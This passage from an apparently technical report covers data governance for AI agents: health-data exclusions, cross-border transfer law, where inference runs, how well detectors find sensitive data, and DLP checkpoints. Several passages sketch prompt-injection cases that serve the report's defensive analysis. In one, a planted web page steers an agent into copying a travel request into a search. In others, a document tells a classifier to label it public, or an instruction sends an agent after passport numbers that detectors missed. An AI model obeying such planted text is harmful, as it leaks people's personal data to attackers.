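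On that reasoning, the calendar entry can be health data even though it contains no medical words. But the ruling concerned publication, and it is less clear how far it applies when software only stores or reads the data and nobody draws the inference. Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference* nevertheless says the practical implications could be significant. Excluding every item from which someone could infer an illness would probably rule out most calendars and many invoices and travel bookings. For scheduling, a company can avoid much of the problem by showing the agent only which times are busy.

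A de-identified record is obviously about health but may not be regulated. The Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR Subtitle A* (2002) exempts health information from the privacy rules once an organisation has properly de-identified it. The organisation can remove a specified list of identifiers or have an expert determine that the risk of identification is very small. A research agent could use these records under an exclusion worded as "no PHI" but not under one worded as "no health data". The narrower "no PHI" wording carries a risk, because an agent that also has access to local news might match a rare disease, an age and a town to a named person.

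An organisation can avoid some of these difficulties by excluding sources instead of recognising content. If an agent has no credentials for the patient database, no software needs to decide which of the database's records are medical. Excluding the database doesn't cover copies elsewhere, such as a diagnosis a doctor pasted into an email. Outsiders can also send excluded data without being asked. A hotel guest may type her verification code into the chat even though the agent directs her to the payment page, so the hotel still needs software to catch the code before the model receives it or the transcript is saved.

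An exclusion, like a tier ceiling, holds against prompt injection if ordinary software keeps the excluded data out of the model's context. A written instruction to ignore health data does not guarantee this protection, because the data is already in the context.

Whether an agent can work without a regulated category of data depends on its job. A hospital can't exclude health data from all its agents, because nearly everything it does involves patients. But it can exclude patient charts from the agent that plans staff rotas, and card security codes from every agent.

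A hospital that uses an agent to summarise charts has to set conditions on the agent's access to patient data, because it cannot exclude the data altogether. It can sign a business associate agreement (BAA), use only the features the agreement covers, disconnect the agent from the open web and give it access to one patient's record at a time. These measures limit how much the agent can reveal and where it can send it. But the record may include a referral letter from outside the hospital, and a BAA does not stop the model from following an instruction hidden in it.

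## Rules on where an agent's data may be processed

A business associate agreement sets out what a model provider may do with patient data, but it might not specify the country where the provider must process that data. HIPAA doesn't require patient data to stay in the United States. Other laws impose duties when data crosses a border, and an agent can send data across several borders in a single task.

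### Residency, localisation and sovereignty

Data residency is where an organisation or its suppliers store or process data. The organisation often chooses the location itself and secures it by contract. Data localisation is a legal duty to keep certain data in a country. Data sovereignty concerns whose courts and authorities can compel someone to hand over the data.

Data that stays in one country can still be within reach of another country's authorities. Suppose a German clinic stores its patient letters in Frankfurt and sends them to a model that runs there, and a US company operates both services. The CLOUD Act, a US law of 2018, requires providers under US jurisdiction to comply with a valid order for data they control, wherever the data is stored. The authorities still need a legal basis such as a warrant, and the provider can contest the order. In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry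 asked Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, to guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. He answered under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened.

By contrast, Article 48 of the GDPR allows recognition of a foreign court's order to hand over personal data only if the order is based on an international agreement, although a company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. The clinic's provider could therefore face a US order that EU law forbids it to obey.

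### EU transfer rules

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. It doesn't require companies to keep data in Europe, so it isn't a localisation law. Under Article 45, a company may send data to a country whose data protection the European Commission has judged adequate. Bird & Bird's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework Survives Legal Challenge* explains that this protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. Without an adequacy decision, a company normally needs a safeguard under Article 46, such as standard contractual clauses, which are Commission-approved terms that the recipient signs. Article 49 adds a few narrow exceptions, including explicit consent.

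In its guidance, the European Data Protection Board, the joint body of Europe's regulators, treats remote access by a separate company abroad as a transfer, even if no one moves a file. In May 2025 the Irish regulator fined TikTok €530 million, mostly because staff in China could remotely access European users' data. TikTok has challenged the decision.

The EU Court of Justice has struck down two agreements that allowed companies to send data to the United States, Safe Harbor in 2015 and its successor, Privacy Shield, in 2020. Both cases followed complaints by the Austrian campaigner Max Schrems. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the Court found both times that US surveillance practices failed EU standards for privacy and redress. The 2020 judgment, known as Schrems II, left standard contractual clauses valid,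 but a company that relies on them must check whether the law in the destination country allows the recipient to comply with them. If it doesn't, the company must add protections or stop the transfer.

The current arrangement, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, dates from July 2023. *Third Time's the Charm?* (Satish, 2026) describes its new Data Protection Review Court, which can give Europeans a binding remedy against unlawful US surveillance. The framework covers only US organisations that have joined it, which numbered more than 3,700 in November 2026 (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*).

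Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, and the court dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice in case C-703/25 P (EUR-Lex, *Appeal brought on 31 October 2025 by Philippe Latombe*, 2025), and the appeal was still pending in November 2026. Scott (2026), in *The Data Deal Propping Up $9.8 Trillion in US-EU Trade Is Fraying*, put the hearing at the end of 2026 at the earliest.

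The framework also depends on US institutions that have since changed. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the promises of companies that join, and the framework's text refers to the agency's independence. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court upheld the President's removal of an FTC commissioner without cause. The EDPB asked the European Commission in July 2026 to review the framework in light of that ruling, and Schrems has said his team is drafting a new challenge. According to Duball, officials on both sides say the ruling has no practical effect on the framework. The European Commission's Louisa Klingvall added that the ruling does not affect the Article 46 safeguards.

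She is right about that ruling, but a defeat over surveillance would be different because, since Schrems II, companies that use standard clauses have had to assess the same US surveillance law that the Court would have found inadequate. A company whose agent calls US services should record which of them rely on the framework, so that it can quickly change the legal basis or switch the tool off.

### US and Chinese rules

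The United States restricts some flows of data on national-security grounds. A Justice Department rule, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025 and covers bulk sensitive data about Americans. The threshold for "bulk" varies by category, and is more than 10,000 people for health data and more than 100 for human genomic data. The rule bans certain transactions, such as selling this data to a buyer in one of six countries of concern: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It allows others, including many supplier contracts, if the US company meets federal security requirements.

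Whether this rule applies depends on who can gain access to the data. It can still apply to data on a server in Ohio if a Chinese company owns half of the contractor that maintains the server. The rule also covers de-identified and encrypted data, so it could apply to a research agent that works on de-identified patient records, even though HIPAA doesn't regulate those records.

China has a true localisation duty. Article 40 of its Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and companies that handle personal information above a set volume, to store in China the personal information they collect there. In March 2024 the government relaxed the thresholds for sending personal information abroad. Most companies may now export non-sensitive information about fewer than 100,000 people a year without a special procedure. Above that they need a standard contract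 or a certification, and from one million people they need a government security assessment. The limits for sensitive information are much lower, and data that the authorities class as "important" needs an assessment at any volume. Some everyday transfers are exempt, such as those necessary to book a flight or hotel.

If a Shanghai office's agent sends customer records to a model in Singapore, each prompt is an export the company may have to count. Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law also forbids companies to give personal data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval, so a provider could face the same conflict as in the EU.

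### Where the model runs

A contract that promises storage in the EU may not specify where inference happens. Inference is the step in which a model processes a prompt and produces an output. In Foundry, Microsoft's service for companies that build their own AI applications, stored data stays in the chosen geography under every option, but prompts may be processed elsewhere. A "global" deployment can process them in any region of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A "data zone" deployment keeps them within the EU or the US, and a "regional" one, according to the documentation as of May 2026, keeps them within a single region. Newer wording that Timewell quotes adds an Asia-Pacific zone and lets regional deployments move prompts between regions in the same geography. A company that had promised its own customers a single location would need to know about this change.

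Amazon Web Services (AWS) also distinguishes between where data is stored and where it is processed. Its *Geographic cross-Region inference* explains that data remains stored in the region where the request starts, while prompts and outputs may move to other regions in the same geography. For example, a request from Virginia may run in Ohio or Oregon. In Europe, a prompt can move from one member state to another, which the GDPR permits but a national rule or a customer's contract may forbid.

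Administrators can enforce these choices in ordinary software. On Azure, they can write a policy that blocks global deployments. On AWS, a request fails if AWS tries to route it to a region the company has barred. An injected instruction can't change either setting unless the agent has an administrator's permissions. Azure's preview feature "instant access" may bypass a policy that inspects deployments, because it runs models in any region without one.

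Routing can also change with demand. Microsoft's "flex routing" lets Copilot process European customers' prompts in the United States, Canada or Australia at peak times. It is on by default for eligible organisations that signed up after 25 March 2026. Older customers have to check whether it is on, and schneider.im's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flex Routing* notes that it may be off for large businesses, schools and public bodies. Microsoft keeps stored data in Europe, apart from limited pseudonymised data. It encrypts data in transit, but the prompt must be readable where the model runs. If an administrator has never checked this setting, an EU-only policy might fail, but only at peak times.

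A provider's commitment on where data is processed may not cover its subprocessors, the suppliers that process data on its behalf. Under its EU Data Boundary, Microsoft commits to storing and processing customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA). In early 2026 Microsoft excluded Anthropic's models in Copilot from that boundary and from the in-country processing commitments it makes to some customers. It turned those models off by default in the EU, EFTA and the UK. However, according to another Microsoft page, a separate setting for Anthropic models in Office applications was on by default for organisations in those regions that joined after 25 March.

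The exclusion is due to end. In November, Microsoft's Lamanna announced in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) that processing of Claude models would move inside the boundary by the end of 2026. According to Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026), Microsoft plans to turn the models on by default on 9 December for EU and EFTA customers who haven't disabled them.

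The change leaves out advanced models such as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which stay off unless an administrator enables them. Anthropic stores the data from those models, and Microsoft's customer agreement doesn't cover it. Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days, or up to two years if its classifiers flag the content as a breach of its usage policy, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits employee use of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

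### One task, several borders

Suppose Anna, who works in Munich, asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon for her colleague Jonas. His travel request mentions that he uses a wheelchair. The company runs the agent's software in Germany and has chosen a model endpoint in Sweden. The agent's search tool is a US service, and a contractor in India looks into runs that go wrong.

| Step | Route | What moves | Border |
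|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent fetches the travel request | Ireland to Germany | Jonas's name, dates and wheelchair use | Within the EU |
| 2. The software sends the context to the model | Germany to Sweden | Anna's message and the travel request | Within the EU |
| 3. The software sends the model's search query | Germany to the US | Whatever the model wrote in the query | **Out of the EU** |
| 4. The results come back | US to Germany | Text from public web pages | Into the EU |
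| 5. The software sends the longer context to the model | Germany to Sweden | Everything so far | Within the EU |
| 6. The contractor opens the log of the run | Germany to India | The whole context | **Out of the EU** |

The model runs in Sweden throughout, but data leaves the EU twice. The model's wording of the query determines how much leaves in step 3. A search for "step-free hotels Lisbon" reveals nothing about Jonas, but adding his name would send health data to the United States.

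Transfer law barely applies to step 4, since the incoming pages contain none of the company's data, but this may be the most dangerous step for security. An attacker could plant an instruction in one of the pages to copy the entire travel request into the next search, and so choose what data crosses the border. Using the Swedish endpoint would not prevent this, because the model would produce the same query wherever it ran.

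Step 6 is easy to overlook because it happens after Anna has her answer. The log holds the full travel request even if the search query was harmless. The Data Privacy Framework doesn't cover an Indian contractor, so the company needs another legal basis, such as standard contractual clauses. Providers can limit what support staff can copy. Microsoft gives staff access to some pseudonymised data through virtual desktops hosted inside the EU boundary, so no data persists outside it. It also has personnel in Europe approve and monitor its engineers' remote access to European customer data, according to Kelly's *Microsoft pats itself on the back over European commitments*. Even with these controls, viewing personal data from abroad may still count as a transfer.

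An operating envelope should therefore list the permitted regions for each tool, log and supplier as well as for the model. Software can compare a tool's registered location with that list before each call, and the data's label can also include permitted regions. But the location check covers only the first recipient. In the Dragos experiment, customers who sent prompts to US-based providers had no say when some of those prompts went on to China.

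### What residency buys

Critics can object that data residency costs money and adds little security. AWS prices global inference about 10 per cent below geographic inference. In December 2024, Azure data zones cost 10 per cent more than global deployments, and regional deployments with reserved capacity cost twice the global hourly rate (Directions on Microsoft, 2024). Azure's global deployments also get new models first. A stolen password works from any country, and an attacker can rent a server in Frankfurt. An agent following an injected instruction could send the payroll file to that server without breaking an EU-only rule.

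The objection is largely correct about security, because a list of permitted regions doesn't distinguish a stranger from the intended recipient. The case for residency is mostly legal. A company that makes fewer transfers has fewer that a court can later declare unlawful. Under Article 83 of the GDPR, fines for unlawful transfers can reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Individuals may also claim damages. In *Bindl v Commission*, in January 2025, the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man who had lost control of data sent to the United States. Even so, Satish thinks the ruling may lead to large class actions, and an agent can make the same unlawful transfer for every customer it serves.

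Data residency does much less to protect data sovereignty. A US company that runs an EU endpoint can still be ordered to hand over data under the CLOUD Act, and customer-held encryption keys offer limited protection when the model has to read the text. An organisation that can't accept this risk can run an openly available model on its own servers or use a provider outside US jurisdiction, but it then gives up the hosted models it might have preferred.

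For a company whose agent handles European health records, paying an extra 10 per cent for inference at a regional endpoint costs little compared with a fine. But the company keeps much of the legal exposure it paid to avoid if it doesn't also change where the search tool and the support log process data.

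## How reliably software finds sensitive data

A rule that keeps health records on European servers works only if software can tell which files are health records. A ban on card data also depends on software recognising the data, as does a ceiling at Internal unless people have labelled every file correctly. A company with a million files can't have staff read them all, so it uses software to scan them for sensitive content and often to apply the labels. If the software mistakes a personnel file for an ordinary one, the agent can open it even though the ceiling check is working correctly.

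### Methods of detection

The simplest way to find sensitive data is to search for text that fits a pattern, such as sixteen digits in groups of four. Davis (2026) writes in *Your Sensitive Data Has Left the Chat* that most detection in companies' data-protection products still relies on such patterns or on keywords.

For card numbers, software can add the Luhn check, which uses the last digit to test the others. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit and subtracts 9 from any result above 9. It then adds up all the digits, and the number passes if the total is divisible by 10. Take 5555 5555 5555 4444, a number that payment companies publish for testing. Each doubled 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each doubled 4 becomes 8. The first twelve digits form six pairs worth 1 + 5, and the last four form two pairs worth 8 + 4:

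6 × (1 + 5) + 2 × (8 + 4) = 60

The number passes. If someone mistypes the last digit as 5, the total is 61 and the number fails. But one in ten random numbers also passes, so a sixteen-digit parcel number will sometimes look like a card number.

Some detectors also accept numbers they haven't checked, but with less confidence. The one in *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026) gives any run of 13 to 19 digits a score of 0.50. Sixteen digits with the usual separators score 0.60, because ordinary numbers rarely have that punctuation. The detector ignores matches that score below 0.4. Raising that threshold to 0.55 would reduce false alarms but miss some real card numbers.

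Exact data matching searches files for values from a table the organisation already has. A hotel chain could load its guests' passport numbers, and the software would flag only files that contain one of them. False alarms are rare, but the software can't find the passport number of a guest who isn't in the table. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, lists this as one of the methods in its data loss prevention product.

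Names have no fixed format, but named-entity recognition can often identify an unfamiliar name from the words around it. It uses a model trained on text in which people have marked the names, places and organisations. *SurrogateShield* (2026) describes Presidio, a free Microsoft tool that combines this method with patterns. The paper also notes that cloud detection services such as Amazon's receive a copy of the text they check, which is the kind of exposure they are meant to reduce. A company with an EU-only rule therefore also has to consider where its detector runs.

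A document classifier assigns a label to a whole document. Developers train it on documents that people have already classified, and it can learn to rely on the markings in those documents rather than on their content. Zainab, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification*, trained six models on US diplomatic cables published by WikiLeaks. A simple model based on word counts was 99.0 per cent accurate on the raw cables, but many of these contained their own markings, such as "(C)" at the start of a confidential paragraph. On a set of 16,000 cables without the markings, its accuracy was 86.3 per cent. A classifier trained on a company's labelled files could have the same problem, and it would then do worst on unmarked files, which are the ones that need labels.

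BERT, a small language model from Google, performed best on the cleaned cables, with an accuracy of 89.1 per cent. It read at most 256 tokens (words or parts of words) of each cable. A classifier with that limit would not read a confidential paragraph about redundancies on page twelve of a project plan.

An organisation can also describe in words what it considers sensitive and ask a large language model to check each document. This can find documents about an unannounced merger, which have no set pattern to search for, but it is slow. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) measured Presidio at 4,931 words per second, BERT at 2,048 and Qwen-72B, a large language model, at 8. At those speeds, a million files of 500 words each would take Presidio just over a day, BERT about three days and Qwen-72B nearly two years, unless the organisation ran many copies at once.

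A language-model classifier is also exposed to prompt injection, because a document could contain a line telling the model to classify it as public. The Luhn check doesn't have this weakness, because its result depends only on the digits of the number and not on the surrounding text.

### Precision, recall and coverage

Recall is the share of sensitive files that the software flags, and precision is the share of flagged files that really are sensitive:

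recall = sensitive files flagged ÷ all sensitive files

precision = sensitive files flagged ÷ all files flagged

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless files that the software flags as sensitive. Coverage is the share of files, or of kinds of sensitive data, that the software can check.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company has 1,000,000 files, of which 3 per cent are sensitive, and that its software has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 2 per cent.

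| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 27,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| Harmless | 19,400 | 950,600 | 970,000 |
| Total | 46,400 | 953,600 | 1,000,000 |

The software misses 3,000 sensitive files. Of the 46,400 files it flags, 27,000 are sensitive, a precision of about 58 per cent. Precision is low despite the small false-positive rate because the company has 32 harmless files for every sensitive one.

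An agent that opens a file at random has a 0.3 per cent chance of opening one of the 3,000. The chance that it opens at least one in n files is:

1 − 0.997ⁿ

This is about 6 per cent for 20 files and about 95 per cent for 1,000. An agent that reads 20 files per task has read 1,000 after 50 tasks.

Precision depends on how common sensitive files are, so a published figure may not apply to another company's files. On the cables, BERT had a precision of 92.2 per cent and a recall of 86.7 per cent, but just over half of the cables were sensitive. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 8 per cent. In a company where only 3 per cent of files are sensitive, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25 per cent.

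The illustration also assumes that the software can open every file. If it could open only 80 per cent of them, and the sensitive files were evenly spread, it would miss 8,400 sensitive files instead of 3,000.

A detector can also have high precision but miss nearly all the sensitive data. *PIIBench* (2026), which pools English test sets, includes a model with a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.02. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors more fairly by setting each one to a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent and then measuring recall. In the illustration, a rate that low would cut the false alarms from 19,400 to 970. The paper's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons, though its developers ran the test.

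### Independent tests

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, tested four detectors of sensitive data on scanned pages from lawsuits against US tobacco companies. The pages come from RVL-CDIP, a public set of 400,000 that researchers use to test software that sorts documents. Annotators checked the set by hand and found sensitive personal data on 15,956 pages, or 4.0 per cent, including 2,342 Social Security numbers. Among the 1,773 annotated documents used in the test, Presidio flagged 97 per cent of those that contained a Social Security number, Google's service 93 per cent, Amazon's 77 per cent and Microsoft's Azure service 70 per cent.

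A Social Security number has no check digit, so detectors often look for a nearby word such as "SSN". They missed numbers whose label was in a column heading far above, and numbers with no label. Seven of the eleven kinds of data that the annotators recorded, including health status, religion and home address, had no support in any of the four detectors. If an envelope excludes health data, these detectors would not help find a health status on a page.

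*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) uses synthetic text in 25 languages with 51 kinds of personal data. It tests five detectors on 1,000 records and reports F1, a score that is high only if precision and recall are both high. It also measures recall separately for the most sensitive data, such as religion, health and date of birth.

| Detector | F1, all data | Recall, most sensitive data |
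|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a small model for finding entities | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

The two large language models did best, but they still missed about a quarter of the most sensitive data. Real text may be harder, because synthetic records tend to state a person's religion or illness plainly. However, Larson and Leach cite a separate study in which language models did worse than simple patterns at finding Social Security numbers. A company could sensibly use patterns for numbers with a fixed format and a language model for the rest.

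Presidio's results also vary widely with the kind of text. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* found that Presidio had a recall of 0.91 and a precision of 0.61 on clinical notes, while a BERT model trained for the task scored 0.99 on both. On chats between maths tutors and their students, *Utility-Preserving De-identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) measured a recall of 0.75 and a precision of only 0.25, because Presidio flagged ordinary numbers as identifiers.

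On unfamiliar text, a detector can miss more sensitive data without raising more false alarms. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a language model's recall fell from 0.917 to 0.787 on text unlike its usual material, while its precision barely changed. Staff notice false alarms because harmless files get blocked, but they get no warning when the software misses a sensitive file. A company that judges its detector by the number of complaints could therefore overlook this decline.

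Software needs to find only one sensitive item to block a file, but it must find every one to redact the file fully. *You Have Been LaTeXpOsEd* (2025) tested language models on 300 synthetic comments like those researchers leave in the source files of their papers. Qwen-2.5 72B found at least one sensitive item in 91 per cent of cases but extracted everything correctly in only 80 per cent. An agent that reads redacted files may therefore see sensitive data that blocking the whole file would have kept from it.

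Detectors and benchmarks disagree partly because people disagree about what is sensitive. In *RedactionBench*, Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) marked up 200 documents and asked 85 people to redact some of them. The participants matched the benchmark on 89.4 per cent of the items it always treats as sensitive, such as passwords, but on only 47.7 per cent of the items whose sensitivity depends on context. The best group of models scored 0.71 out of 1 on the full set. On the 48 documents that people also redacted, the models averaged 0.81 and the people 0.77. Before a company can measure recall for context-dependent data, it has to decide what its own staff should count as sensitive.

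Vendors' figures deserve more caution. Nightfall, which sells data loss prevention software, reports a precision of about 95 per cent for its detectors. It also claims that Microsoft Purview has 25 per cent lower precision and 50 per cent lower recall. Nightfall has a commercial interest in this comparison, and a precision figure means little without the share of sensitive files in the test. None of the independent tests described here measured Purview's built-in detectors, so they can't confirm or refute Nightfall's claim about Purview. They also didn't cover exact data matching.

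Developers who publish a benchmark along with their own detector have a similar advantage. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) reports an accuracy of 95.0 per cent for its author's system and 76.9 per cent for GPT-5. The author acknowledges that he tuned his system, but not the commercial models, to the benchmark's categories and output format.

### Files and facts that detectors miss

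A gap in coverage can be worse than low recall, because the software misses every sensitive file in the gap. For example, a text detector can't check scanned pages or photographs until other software has recognised the words, and that step introduces errors. When Larson and Leach changed only the text-recognition software, the accuracy of models that sort pages into types such as letters and invoices changed by 4.1 to 8.3 percentage points.

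File formats cause similar gaps. Microsoft's *Azure Language Document PII redaction* lists PDF, Word's .docx and plain text as the formats its service processes directly, so a company would have to convert a payroll spreadsheet first. Hoitingh reports that Microsoft is only now extending Purview's protections to old Office formats, which many companies still have in their archives. He also warns that Purview's data loss prevention doesn't scan files that people upload directly into a prompt, though Microsoft has announced a preview of this.

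A pattern can find text in source code that looks like an access key, but it can't distinguish a working key from an example in the documentation, as *PolicyGuard* (2026) notes. *PolicyGuard* also points out that common pattern-based tools don't recognise Korean text marked "internal only" as restricted. When *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran OpenAI's Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic examples, non-English addresses were the largest group of missed items. A multinational company should therefore test its detector in every language its staff use.

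The hardest sensitive facts to find are those that match no known pattern, such as the appointment at Elm House or the possible takeover in Leeds. Conversely, *Towards Contextual Sensitive Data Detection* (2025) notes that Presidio and Google's service treat any match to a known pattern as sensitive, regardless of context. They would flag a phone number in a public directory as readily as one in a patient's file. A language model can consider more of the context, but if it checks files one at a time, it will miss a takeover whose clues are spread across three of them.

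### Why random sampling understates the risk

The 6 per cent figure is for an agent that opens files at random, but agents usually search for files relevant to a task. Suppose a manager asks an agent about planned redundancies, and ten of the files that match the search are sensitive. At 90 per cent recall, the chance that the software missed at least one of them is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. An agent that answers questions about opening hours would rarely open such files, and its risk could be well below 6 per cent.

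Detection errors also tend to cluster. If a personnel department used a form with the Social Security number far below its column heading, the detector might miss nearly every copy. An agent working for that department could then open unflagged sensitive files every day, even while the detector's average recall across the company remained high.

An attacker can exploit these errors by injecting an instruction that makes the agent search for sensitive data, such as passport numbers. The software blocks the files it has flagged, but the agent can read the ones it missed, and the attacker doesn't need to know which files those are. The instruction itself may be in a file with no sensitive data, which these detectors aren't designed to flag because they look for secrets, not hostile text.

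A company can estimate the risk for a particular agent by running the searches the agent normally makes and having a person check the results. Random checks are still useful, but they need large samples to measure how many sensitive files the software misses. In the illustration, checking a hundred flagged files would be enough to show that precision is around 58 per cent, but a thousand unflagged files would include only about three that the software had missed.

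*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a gateway between a company and outside models. The gateway uses patterns and a trained model to detect sensitive data, but the paper presents detection as a way to reduce exposure, alongside data classification and contracts with providers. The remaining risk is another reason to exclude entire sources that an agent doesn't need.

### Automatic labelling and unscanned files

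Purview can run its detectors over stored files and label those that match. An administrator can first run a simulation to see which files a policy would label. According to Hoitingh, Microsoft is raising the limits to 500,000 files labelled per organisation per day and 20 million files per simulation. Under the new daily limit, Purview could label the 46,400 flagged files in the illustration in less than a day.

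Automatic labelling turns the detector's mistakes into labels. In the illustration, 19,400 harmless files would be labelled Confidential, and the agent would lose access to them. The 3,000 missed files would keep their old label or have none. If the agent read a missed file labelled Internal, an auditor who compared the labels on the files it had opened with its ceiling would find nothing wrong.

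Labels can also change when a vendor updates its detectors. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) warns that planned improvements to Purview's built-in detectors will change what its policies match, and advises testing for unexpected blocks and gaps. A company could test each new detector version on a set of hand-checked files before letting it label anything.

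The company also has to decide what an agent may do with a file that no software has scanned. Treating it like a file that passed a scan is a mistake. In the illustration, about 0.3 per cent of the files that passed are sensitive. If unscanned files resemble the rest of the collection, 3 per cent of them are sensitive. An agent that opened 20 unscanned files at random would then have a 46 per cent chance of reading a sensitive one. The risk may be higher, because the software often fails on old paperwork stored as images, which can include personnel records.

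The safest default is to block unscanned files and scan each one when the agent first asks for it. At its measured speed, BERT could check a 500-word file in about a quarter of a second. A file that the scanner can't read should stay blocked until a person has looked at it. This could make an old archive almost useless to the agent, so a company might set defaults by location, such as Confidential for the personnel department's folders and Public for copies of published brochures. These defaults depend on people filing documents in the right place, so a brochure folder that anyone can write to should not default to Public.

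## Data loss prevention for prompts, retrieval and agent outputs

Companies also check data as it moves, using data loss prevention (DLP) software. DLP inspects content or labels at chosen points, such as outgoing email, and warns the user, masks the data or blocks the transfer. It can read a file's existing label or use the same kinds of detector that label stored files, in which case it makes the same errors. DLP was easier in the early 2000s, when staff worked in one office and sensitive data could leave only by a few routes, such as email and USB drives, according to IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?*

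### Five checkpoints

Data loss prevention (DLP) software can inspect an agent's data at five points: the user's prompt, the documents the agent retrieves, the arguments of its tool calls (such as a recipient and a message), the answer it shows the user, and the network traffic. For example, a payroll manager might ask her agent to deal with her unanswered email, which includes a stranger's question about engineers' salaries.

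| Checkpoint | What passes through it | Does it include the salaries? |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompt | "Deal with my unanswered email" | No |
| Retrieved documents | The stranger's message and the payroll file | Yes |
| Tool-call arguments | The reply and the stranger's address | Yes |
| Answer shown | "I have replied to five messages" | No |
| Network traffic | The context on its way to the model, and the reply on its way to the stranger | Yes, but often encrypted |

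Checking only prompts and answers would miss this leak. Blocking the payroll file at retrieval would prevent it but would also stop the agent from doing any payroll work.

### Prompts

Microsoft's DLP for Copilot can search a prompt for card numbers, passport numbers and other types of data that the customer defines. One kind of rule stops Copilot from responding to a prompt that contains such data. Another only stops Copilot from searching the web, so it can still answer from the customer's own files.

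Office365ITPros' *Purview Launches New DLP Policy to Control Copilot Prompts* (2025) reported that the blocking rule was entering preview, with general release planned for late March 2026. In April Microsoft's documentation still called it a preview, although a Microsoft blog post describes it as entering general availability. In May Microsoft (2026) listed the version for government clouds as in development. Administrators should therefore check whether their organisation has the rule and whether it is set to block prompts, because Microsoft's default policy starts in a simulation mode that only logs matches.

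Both rules check only the text someone types, so an employee who can't paste a list of card numbers into Copilot can still attach the same list as a spreadsheet.

The web-search rule has a less obvious gap because it depends on the user's prompt, not the query the model later writes. When Anna asked for a hotel for Jonas, her message didn't mention his wheelchair, which was in the travel request. A rule like this would have allowed the search even if the model had mentioned his name and wheelchair in the query.

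Microsoft offers rules that warn or block people who use a browser on a managed Windows computer to share sensitive information with AI sites their company doesn't control. These rules suit an employee who pastes text into a chatbot, but they don't cover an agent that calls a model from a server.

### Retrieved documents

Software can check a document's label at retrieval, before the text enters the context. Microsoft has released this feature for Copilot. An administrator lists the labels to exclude, and Copilot doesn't use the content of items that have them. It may still cite those items as sources, and a file name such as "Redundancies, March" could itself reveal sensitive information.

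According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule covers files stored in SharePoint Online and OneDrive, files open in Office, and emails sent since 1 January 2025. It does not cover earlier emails or any calendar invitations. The rule relies on labels, and Copilot's content rules apply to prompts rather than stored files, so Copilot does not block a stored file full of card numbers if nobody has labelled it.

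### The Copilot failure of early 2026

For several weeks in early 2026, Copilot Chat summarised email labelled Confidential in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders, even where a company's DLP policy excluded such email from Copilot. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) quotes an advisory of 3 February in which Microsoft attributed the fault (CW1226324) to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items in those folders despite their labels. Other folders appeared to be unaffected.

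The Stack's *28 days later Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore* gives a timeline based on Microsoft's alerts to customers. Microsoft logged the problem on 3 February and within three hours had identified the code issue and begun to deploy a fix. A week later, it dated the problem to 21 January. Office365ITPros takes this as the day customers first reported the fault, in which case the fault may be older. The Stack considers it unclear whether the date refers to the first reports or to an update that broke the rule.

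The first alert described the fault only as Copilot "improperly summarizing email messages", and few people noticed it until BleepingComputer, a technology news site, covered the fault two weeks later. On 18 February Microsoft said it was contacting some affected users. The next day it was still monitoring the rollout of the fix to the remaining systems, and expected to finish by its next update, due on 24 February.

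Microsoft later told The Stack that it had deployed the fix to enterprise customers worldwide. It said the fault affected emails that users had written themselves and gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see. It also said its access controls and data protection policies had "remained intact", but acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the emails. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could also read whole threads in these folders, including incoming messages. That would be consistent with Microsoft's claim about access, because the user had already received those messages.

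But companies had written the policy to keep certain text away from Copilot even when the user was entitled to read it. A user who gets a summary of a confidential email can paste it into a message to someone else, perhaps without realising where it came from. The Stack had also asked whether sensitive information had leaked across boundaries within organisations, and Microsoft did not address this directly in its statement.

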